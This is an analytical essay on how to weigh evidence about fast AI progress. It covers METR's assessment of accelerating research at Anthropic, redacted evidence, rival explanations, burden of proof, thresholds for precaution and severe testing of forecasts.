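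Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's record is better evidence of that independence than his assurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also said that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

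Both criticisms made Anthropic's situation look more worrying. They show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but not that it would have published a reassuring result. The best evidence that it would have is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. According to Zvi, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

The formula for an unreliable study also works for an unreliable witness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A reliable investigator would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't, while an unreliable one would report it half the time in either case. If she is 80% sure that METR is reliable, its report of a doubling has a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 and raises her probability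 to 51%. If a critic lowers her trust in METR to 50%, the ratio is about 2.2 and her probability is 35%. She has good reason to be less sure than someone who has seen the data, but no good reason to ignore the report.

### What we can infer from the redactions

Nobody outside could have found a flaw in the redacted evidence, so the absence of known flaws hardly counts in its favour.

Anthropic chose what to leave out of METR's published case, so the thinness of that case is not a good reason to suspect that METR had nothing better. METR submitted about 100 pages and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

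If he is right, the stronger the evidence, the more reason Anthropic had to remove it. The redactions might then be slight evidence that the acceleration is real, since a company with less to hide might have redacted less. But a company might also redact heavily out of habit or to hide weaknesses, so we can learn very little from the redactions about how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. This is a different problem, because METR can't know whether that data would have changed its mind.

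Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR partly agrees, conceding that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR adds in its summary, which appeared in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR's conclusion is therefore a judgement about ambiguous data, and other experts might judge the same data differently.

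In mid-October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, which can still remove some details of how Anthropic builds its models.

### Higher spending and a low starting point

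The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano do not dispute that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. According to Naam's short summary, their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies can also spend money on other things. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points to the compute that companies use to run finished models. Anthropic's AI agents need this compute to write code, design experiments and analyse results, and every leading company has greatly increased it.

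Companies get help from AI partly by spending on agents, so the two causes partly overlap. In an invented example, progress has a speed of 1 with the old models and the old budget, 1.2 with only a bigger budget, 1.1 with only better models, and 1.9 with both. Without the better models, Anthropic would lose 0.7 of the 0.9 it gained, or 78%. Without the bigger budget, it would lose 0.8 of the 0.9, or 89%. METR could then be correct that AI caused most of the acceleration, and the economists could also be correct that spending did. To tell whether they disagree, we would need to know what each thinks would have happened without the cause the other names.

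Another possible explanation is that Anthropic used to progress unusually slowly. Naam says much of its acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and METR lists a low early growth rate as one reason its estimate might be too high. Suppose scores on the index normally rise by 14 points a year, but Anthropic's rose by only nine a year before October 2025 and have risen by 17 a year since. Anthropic is then progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.2 times as fast as normal. The measured ratio would be accurate, but much of the increase could be explained without any help from AI.

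OpenAI's figures give this explanation some support. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the best models of all companies since late 2024. The Russian site iXBT reported the comparison in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although by October its agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's speed, we would expect a larger difference. But the two periods overlap, so Epoch's figure already includes some of any recent acceleration. OpenAI may also use its agents less effectively than Anthropic does.

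The OpenAI figures are therefore evidence against the claim that the whole industry has doubled its speed. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and they are barely relevant to whether Anthropic's own index is rising faster.

### Checking the 16 and nine minutes

Naam's figures of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, come from data that the two companies published about their own researchers. He read the Google figure from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, and the chart covers only one period.

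OpenAI's summary of its data gives success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. We can roughly check Naam's figure by fitting METR's formula for the odds of success to those rates, using the geometric mean of each range as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Reported success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
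| Calculated task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation only loosely supports Naam's figure. The calculated 16 minutes is far below the lengths in OpenAI's summary, and it changes greatly with small changes in the reported rates. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated length at 80% success would be 36 minutes. The calculation also leaves out Naam's allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

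The table also suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. Over seven months, the calculated task length grew by less than a third at 80% success but by a factor of 2.6 at 50%, which means it doubled about every five months. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit agents. Success also depends heavily on the type of work, with OpenAI's agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

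### Whether the findings conflict

METR estimated how fast benchmark scores are rising at Anthropic, while Naam estimated the length of tasks that AI at OpenAI and Google can reliably complete. AI at Anthropic may be improving twice as fast as before and still fail at many tasks that take an hour. Naam's figures are evidence against the claim that AI can reliably do long research tasks, a claim METR did not make in its assessment.

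Faster progress on benchmarks need not mean equally fast progress in real research, which makes the conflict between the two findings less direct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes narrow improvement, on benchmarks of AI research, from broad improvement, at economically valuable tasks. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. This weakens the inference from the index to research in general, but not the measurement itself.

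An assistant can be useful even if it often fails, so being reliable for only 16 minutes at a time may not prevent AI from doubling the speed of research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and seldom contributes on its own. Suppose an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, and a researcher spends 15 minutes checking each result and does the task herself if the agent fails. On average she spends 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 1.9 hours, instead of three. She would gain nothing if checking took about an hour and 23 minutes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

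A harder question is whether this kind of help is large enough. Cotra works backwards from METR's result. AI progress depends on training compute and on better methods. If training compute did not speed up, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, and she settles on a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula gives

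speed of finding better methods = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to find better methods two to three times as fast. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten. She notes that this is close to the result of an informal Slack poll, in which Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called such polls very weak evidence, so the match adds little support for her estimate.

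OpenAI's survey points to a much smaller effect. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents make each person worth about 1.7 people, far below ten, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily.

This is the clearest tension between the companies' data. Anthropic may get much more out of AI than OpenAI does, or the question about headcount may be too hypothetical to measure speed. Cotra's calculation may overestimate the labour required, for instance because compute for experiments grew faster than she assumes. Or AI may have caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. We can't choose between these explanations using the public evidence, but the redacted evidence might help.

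Cotra adds in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That needs a separate argument, because AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. Wu's model depends on elasticities, which are the percentage changes in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% better AI adds 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of extra effort makes AI 0.6% better, then an initial 1% improvement leads to a second of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3%, a third of 0.09% and so on, for a total of about 1.4%. The process sustains itself only if the product of the elasticities is at least 1.

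Wu's rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet that strong, though it seems to be strengthening. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but adds that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. These calculations are evidence against an imminent runaway process, not against the doubling that METR reported. Wu's paper dates from September, before METR published its assessment. If AI caused most of the doubling, that would be a reason to raise such estimates. How far to raise them depends on METR's reasons for crediting AI and on its analysis of bottlenecks, both of which Anthropic redacted.

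## Who has to prove what when a forecast is disputed?

People on both sides of disputes about AI tend to say that the other side has the burden of proof. For example, they may disagree about whether METR must prove that AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic or doubters must prove that it hasn't. "Burden of proof" may mean a duty to present evidence, or a rule for what to believe or do if nobody presents enough.

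### Burdens in court and in argument

Lawyers distinguish at least two burdens, as Walton and Macagno explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or jury is still in doubt at the end, and this burden stays with the same party throughout the trial. The burden of production is a duty to offer evidence on a particular issue, and it can pass back and forth. In a case like Roger Reeves's, the employee first has to offer some evidence of discrimination. The employer then has to offer another reason for the dismissal, but the employee must still persuade the jury.

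The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore gave an example from outside the courts, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B opposes the investment. M will invest only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable. B can therefore succeed by leaving M in doubt, without proving that the investment would lose money. Walton and Macagno use the term "dissent" for an argument in which only one side has a claim to prove. If B also claims that the property will lose money, the argument is a "dispute", and B has to support that claim.

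Critics of AI forecasts can easily move from doubting a forecast to claiming it is wrong without noticing. Someone who points out that METR's graph doesn't show why AI is improving needs no evidence that the improvement will stop, unless he also predicts that it will.

Bodlović (2020) describes the everyday burden of proof as a duty to support your position once somebody challenges it. Because nobody has time to answer every challenge, *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) separates the duty to give arguments from the duty to have evidence. If you mention that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody expects you to argue for it, but someone who denies it should explain why. You both still need evidence for what you believe. The philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury had argued that the burden should normally fall equally on both sides when people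 want only to find out the truth. Aijaz and colleagues agree about the duty to have evidence.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could not publicly give all the reasons for the conclusion of its report on Anthropic, but it could still have had enough evidence for that conclusion.

### What to believe when neither side has good evidence

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that writers on argument had too quickly borrowed the burden of proof from law. A court has to decide for one party or the other, so it needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Two people discussing an AI forecast don't need to reach a verdict. One of them can raise her estimate of its probability from 30% to 40%, and whether that crosses a threshold matters only when she has to act. On this view, the burden of proof in ordinary reasoning depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and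 how bad the consequences of getting it wrong would be.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether people judge arguments in roughly this way. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The average was 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source and 3.2 when it came from an unreliable one, such as street interviews with passers-by. Ratings were slightly higher when the listener was already more inclined to believe the claim (4.5 against 4.3). The two descriptions of the listener, "fairly convinced" and "sort of believed", may have been too similar to make much difference.

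Walton and Macagno reply that everyday arguments have much the same structure as legal ones, and that we can't tell whether an argument is relevant unless we know what each side set out to prove. They are right about the duties of people in a debate. But someone who is right can still lose a debate by arguing badly, so the audience shouldn't decide what to believe by asking who won.

For beliefs, the default is the prior probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI's time horizon will keep doubling at least every six months until the end of 2029. If both sides then offer her evidence and all of it turns out to be worthless, she should go back to 40%. She shouldn't conclude that the doubling will slow just because nobody has proved that it won't, since the same reasoning would let somebody else conclude that it will continue. Walton and Macagno quote a description of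 this style of argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

"Progress will soon slow" is as much a forecast as "progress will continue". To support it, a forecaster needs a reason to expect a slowdown, such as a coming shortage of computing power, and a reason to expect it soon.

A reader who knows nothing except how long a trend has lasted can still find a rough prior. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, mentions the sunrise problem, which asks how confident someone who knew no astronomy should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic answer implies that if something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it will also happen the next m times is

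(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

METR's trend has held for about seven years. Based on that record alone, the chance that it will hold for another three is 8/11, or 73%. This estimate ignores everything we know about chips, money and research, any of which could change the answer a great deal. But even someone who knew only how long the trend had lasted would have no reason to treat either continuation or slowdown as the safe assumption.

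People can also hold on to a default for too long. Doctors once believed that ulcers required excess stomach acid, and they dismissed two researchers who blamed a bacterium. In 1988 the researchers ran a double-blind trial in which antibiotics did better than the standard treatment, but America's National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. According to a passage quoted on the course website FutureLearn, doctors had placed "too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory". A high prior for the acid theory may have been reasonable at first, but a good trial should have lowered it considerably.

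### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict explosive growth. He rejects the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and says it requires extraordinary evidence. Each entry in the table is the likelihood ratio that all the evidence together would need to meet this requirement.

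| Prior probability | To reach 2% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Already above it | 4 | 76 |
| 1% | 2 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 999 | 18,981 |

A completely reliable study in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 9. Three independent studies of that quality would have a combined ratio of 729, which is not enough to raise a claim's probability from 0.1% to 50%. It is reasonable to reject a claim provisionally if its prior is low, the evidence so far is much too weak to overcome that prior, and little would be lost if the rejection were wrong. Provisional rejection means giving the claim a low probability and reconsidering it when new evidence comes in.

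Thorstad gives several reasons for a low prior. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's work can't be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. And rapid growth often stops. In 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad reports that the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

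These examples support his main point, that a few years of rapid growth are weak evidence that it will continue over many orders of magnitude. He is less convincing when he argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Every 400 points on the usual chess scale multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that grow exponentially.

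Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had. His evidence is older than METR's graph, which is now an obvious candidate. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow a thousandfold in about three years. That would meet his challenge only if a time horizon a thousand times as long meant roughly a thousandfold increase in intelligence, which METR doesn't claim.

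Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, thought the burden was lighter. His claim was also weaker than the one Thorstad attacks. He gave AI a more than 10% chance of being able to automate nearly all the work of advancing science and technology by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060. He recognised that many people first react by thinking "That's too wild", and suggested that they usually have some simple comparison in mind, such as a founder who says that her company will be the next Google, when so many other start-ups have failed to become that.

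How much evidence an AI forecast needs depends heavily on what it is compared with. An Open Philanthropy report gave a best guess of 13% for such AI by 2060, based on little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. Going from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. He also claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. Starting from a prior of one in a thousand, which he thought reasonable before considering what is special about the present, that requires a ratio of roughly 180 to 430. The two claims differ, but a sceptic who treats AI forecasts as claims about a unique moment in history will demand far more evidence than one who compares them with other long research programmes.

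The description of Into AI Safety's podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* says that people keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". This is acceptable in itself, since weaker claims need less evidence. A forecaster who gives up the intelligence explosion can still defend a prediction of a superhuman coder in 2027, but she can't keep conclusions that depended on the explosion. Thorstad points out that if AI improves more slowly, people have more time to react, and it is harder to explain how one system could overpower everyone else.

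### When a precaution is worth taking

People often have to act before they know whether a claim is true. Suppose a flood barrier costs a town £1 million and would prevent £50 million of damage if there were a flood. If C is the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avert and p the probability of the disaster without it, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

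Here C / L is 1/50, so the town should build the barrier if the chance of a flood during the barrier's lifetime is above 2%. An opponent of the plan has to argue that the chance is below 2% or that the figures for C and L are wrong. It isn't enough to say that a flood is unlikely or that nobody has proved there will be one. If the barrier cost £30 million, its supporters would have to argue that the chance is above 60%.

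Most precautions against unlikely disasters turn out to have been unnecessary. If 100 towns each face a 5% chance of a flood and all build barriers, about 95 of them will never need one. Together, the 100 towns spend £100 million and avert £250 million of damage. The fact that a disaster didn't happen is therefore poor evidence that preparing for it was a mistake.

Some people similarly derive a standard of proof for criminal trials from the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, certain of guilt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns that this threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals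 for each wrongful conviction. Suppose that, on the evidence, 500 defendants are each 99% likely to be guilty and another 500 are each 1% likely. Juries that follow the rule will wrongly convict about five people and wrongly acquit about five. Similarly, we can't tell whether a government set the right threshold for precautions by counting false alarms and missed disasters.

Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* that if courts aim to maximise social welfare, the best standard of proof depends on how much liability deters harm and how much it discourages useful activity. Traditional rules, such as "more likely than not", rest on largely different considerations. A government deciding about AI likewise has no special reason to wait for a probability of 50%.

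The formula ignores the possibility that precautions do harm or fail. A rule that slows AI could also delay new medicines, for example. If that adds an expected loss of 2 to the cost of 1, the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. As for failure, Thorstad suggests that safety research done now could prove irrelevant to future kinds of AI. If a precaution has a one in ten chance of working, its expected benefit is a tenth as large and the threshold rises from 2% to 20%.

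The size of the loss is also disputed. With C still at 1, the threshold is 10% if L is 10 and 0.2% if L is 500. The median AI specialist put the risk of extinction at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, so at a threshold of 2% only the specialist would take the precaution. Both would take it at 0.2%, and neither would at 10%.

The most serious difficulty is that an enormous loss seems to justify almost any precaution. If L is a trillion times C, the formula justifies acting on any probability above one in a trillion, and anybody could demand our money by describing a large enough disaster. One answer is that we have no idea whether a precaution would make such a remote disaster more or less likely. Another is to use the formula only with probabilities that somebody can support with evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any estimate of extinction risk has such support. Their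 objection doesn't apply to every precaution against AI, since some would be worthwhile just for preventing smaller and more familiar harms.

### Must developers prove that AI is safe?

Many advocates of precaution say that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, and that critics shouldn't have to show that the systems are dangerous. One good argument for this is that the companies have most of the evidence. The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way about employers, who know best why they dismissed someone. This argument supports a burden of production, under which a company that withholds evidence can't benefit from its absence.

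The companies also make most of the profit, while many people who never agreed to the risk would share the harm. This is a reason to give the companies the burden of persuasion too, as regulators do with makers of new medicines. Aijaz and colleagues accept that people usually need more evidence for a claim than against it before doing something that would be extremely risky if the claim were false. For example, a teacher needs better evidence to take children onto a building site than to keep them away.

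Nobody can prove that a powerful technology is completely safe, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban, which has drawbacks too. A fairer rule would state how low the risk has to be. If a company fails to show that its system meets that standard, the government may be right to stop its release, even though the failure doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

### Acting on a flawed model

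After listing the faults in the AI 2027 model, titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on it. He advised them to plan for extreme uncertainty and to avoid anything that would end badly if they were wrong about AI.

One reader replied that people who carry on as before are also betting on a model of the future, usually the unstated one that the world won't change much. The reader thought saving less for a few years or postponing children was a fair hedge, because neither would ruin someone's life if AI progressed slowly. The reader also doubted that every decision has a safe middle course. For example, someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert.

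The reply is right that inaction needs a justification, but a formal model isn't always better than rough judgement. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries with government debts above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to defend spending cuts. Three years later, other economists found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries. After correcting this and changing some disputed choices of data and method, they put the average at 2.2%. Readers who trusted the −0.1% figure might have done better with a vague belief that large debts can be harmful.

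How much a flawed model should affect a decision depends on how close the decision is. The reader who thought the AI 2027 model 20% likely to be sound used its corrected output to raise her estimate of the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 10% to 14%. That should change her plans only if her threshold for acting lies between those figures. If a precaution is worth taking at 5%, her original estimate was already high enough, and if leaving university makes sense only at 50%, her new estimate is still too low. Titotal's warning is therefore most useful for major decisions that are hard to reverse, and the reply is most useful for minor ones.

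### One standard for both sides

People often choose their standard of proof to suit the conclusion they want. Scott Alexander described this habit in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who said that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that the cows he took are no longer theirs because nothing stays the same, yet he expects the bank to return the money he deposits.

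Alexander's other example is a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, he asks for stronger statistics, then for a randomised trial, and then for proof that nobody has hidden unfavourable results. Each request is reasonable, but when someone finds a statistically insignificant sign of harm in six restaurants in Ohio, he declares the question settled.

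Both sides of the AI debate can fail this test. A believer in rapid progress might dismiss METR's 2025 trial because it had only 16 developers, yet cite the informal poll of Anthropic's staff about their productivity. A sceptic might reject METR's time horizons because METR timed only around three people per task, yet accept the shaky 16-minute figure for OpenAI. A company would also fail if it told investors to expect rapid progress but told regulators that the same forecast was too speculative to act on.

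Titotal is fairly even-handed about belief, since he rejected the AI 2027 curve without endorsing a rival. His advice about action is more one-sided, because he warned people against acting on a bad forecast and said much less about the risks of failing to prepare. Thorstad supports his scepticism with evidence as well as the burden of proof. But his arguments don't give a date, so anyone who cites him to show that AI progress will slow by 2028 needs further evidence. Advocates of precaution who ask developers to prove that AI is safe should also be prepared to estimate the harm their own proposals might do.

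It can be fair to demand more evidence for one side of a dispute than for the other. Someone who gives a claim a 1% prior is right to want more evidence for it than against it, and a government may act on weaker evidence when a precaution has few downsides. But whoever sets unequal standards should be able to state their prior or the downsides they considered, and should judge a study's quality in the same way whichever side it supports. If they don't, their opponents have a reason to distrust their choice of evidence. Their opponents still have to answer their objections, because a biased critic may still be right that a study is too weak.

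## What evidence would confirm or refute a forecast of fast AI progress?

People can argue about an AI forecast for years, even when they hold both sides to the same standard, because almost any forecaster can point to something that has gone as she expected. To learn whether that outcome supports her forecast, we have to ask what would probably have happened if the forecast were wrong.

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis H only to the extent that H has passed a test that "probably would have found evidence that H is false" if it were false. She calls such a test severe. Suppose someone predicts that AI will transform the economy by 2030 and points out that a better model came out this month. AI companies release better models every few months and would probably do so whether or not a transformation was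 coming, so the new release is not a severe test of the prediction.

Mayo's standard is stricter than requiring a likelihood ratio above 1. The new model may be slightly more probable if the prediction is true, and so may support it a little, but she would not count it as a serious test.

### Benchmarks at their ceiling and floor

A benchmark can't test a forecast once the best models pass nearly everything in it. A slightly better model and a far better one would both score close to the maximum, so scores that level off there are not evidence that progress has stopped. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to set upper and lower bounds on its ability. The tasks behind METR's first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), and by early 2026 the best models could do many of them. METR warned that it could not reliably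 measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had then.

Adding harder tasks makes the test informative again. With METR's first set of tasks, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With the larger set of January 2026, it was 2.3 times the estimate. But the larger set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

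A test can also be too hard to measure progress. In METR's test-design task, no model produced a useful design. If the next models also score zero, they may have made no progress or come much closer to a useful design. A score that gave partial credit would show which had happened.

METR has proposed a metric for AI research called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement, with the AI cheaper below that amount and the human cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 made no real progress, Claude Opus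 4.8 gained about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Research budgets are far higher, so the metric has plenty of room to register either fast or slow progress.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour by feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who pushed a child into a river needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who jumped in to save the child needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since no behaviour could have counted against the theory, none could support it either. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) points out that researchers can create the same problem by searching through data until something fits. An AI forecaster can create it by choosing the benchmark, the success rate and the starting date after seeing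 the results.

Resolution criteria are meant to prevent this by specifying in advance which observation will make a forecast right or wrong. They have to be quite detailed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised to take certain security and monitoring measures by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) In August 2026 Anthropic believed it had not reached that point. METR later estimated the speed-up at about two, with anything from 1.3 to 3 possible, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She is probably right if the threshold requires only a best estimate of about two, but not if it requires near certainty that the figure is at least two.

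The measured pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. Anyone who sets a threshold of "two years of progress in one" should therefore specify the models, the index and the earlier period used for comparison.

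Zvi also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's best estimate is well above that range, which counts against his expectation, though the lowest value METR thought plausible is right at the top of it. A prediction of only "some acceleration" would have fitted almost any result.

A usable forecast might be that by 31 December 2027 at least one publicly available model will have an 80% time horizon of 24 hours or more on METR's current tasks, according to METR's first published estimate. The forecaster should also specify how to judge the forecast if METR replaces those tasks, because new tasks can change the measured trend.

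Scientists use a similar method called preregistration, in which they publish their plan before collecting data. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration doesn't help readers judge the severity of a test, in Mayo's sense, if researchers may depart from the plan, because each departure raises the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount. A forecaster therefore has good reason to report the result by her original criteria first, even if she now prefers another measure. She can then argue for the new measure, and readers can see how much the change helps her.

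### Telling two growth rates apart

Suppose one forecaster says that the best time horizon doubles every four months, and another says every 12 months. The first forecast implies three doublings after a year, or an eightfold rise, while the second implies one doubling.

METR's measurements are uncertain, say by a factor of 2, or one doubling, in either direction. If this range is a 95% confidence interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling, and the variance, its square, is about 0.25. Growth in doublings is the difference between the measurements at the start and the end. If their errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the growth is about 0.5.

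Let x be the number of doublings observed, m₁ the number predicted by the four-month hypothesis and m₂ the number predicted by the 12-month hypothesis. If the errors follow a bell curve,

likelihood ratio = exp([(x − m₂)² − (x − m₁)²] / (2 × 0.5))

where exp(y) means 2.718 raised to the power y. Suppose METR observes 2.5 doublings. That is 1.5 away from the slow prediction and 0.5 away from the fast one, so the ratio is exp(2.25 − 0.25) = exp(2), or about 7. The result favours the four-month hypothesis by about 7 to 1.

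After three months, the hypotheses predict 0.75 and 0.25 doublings. Even if METR observes exactly 0.75, the likelihood ratio is exp(0.25), or about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. The table shows how the ratio changes with time.

| Months between measurements | Doublings if one takes 4 months | Doublings if one takes 12 months | Likelihood ratio if the 4-month prediction comes exactly true | Chance that the result favours the wrong hypothesis |
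|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 55 | 8% |
| 18 | 4.5 | 1.5 | About 8,100 | 2% |

We shouldn't take the ratio of 8,100 literally, because large errors are probably more common than a bell curve implies. But the table shows why a single new point on METR's graph, a few months after the last one, should change few minds. Better measurement can shorten the wait. If each measurement were uncertain by a factor of only 1.4, waiting three months would be as informative as waiting six months is now.

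A reader who gave the two hypotheses equal chances would be 88% sure of the four-month hypothesis after seeing 2.5 doublings, while one who had given it only a 10% chance would be 45% sure. The test was still fairly severe, because if the doubling time were 12 months, there would be less than a 2% chance of seeing at least 2.5 doublings. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, treats well-tested claims and highly probable claims as different goals, and thinks this explains why experts so often disagree about statistical reform. The two readers could agree on how severe the test was and still disagree on how probable the forecast is.

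The calculation compares only two hypotheses, and both could be false. If METR observed exactly two doublings, the ratio would be 1, and the natural conclusion would be that the doubling time is six months. The calculation also allows only for random error. If METR's human timings are inflated more for longer tasks, some of the observed doublings are not real, and waiting longer won't remove them.

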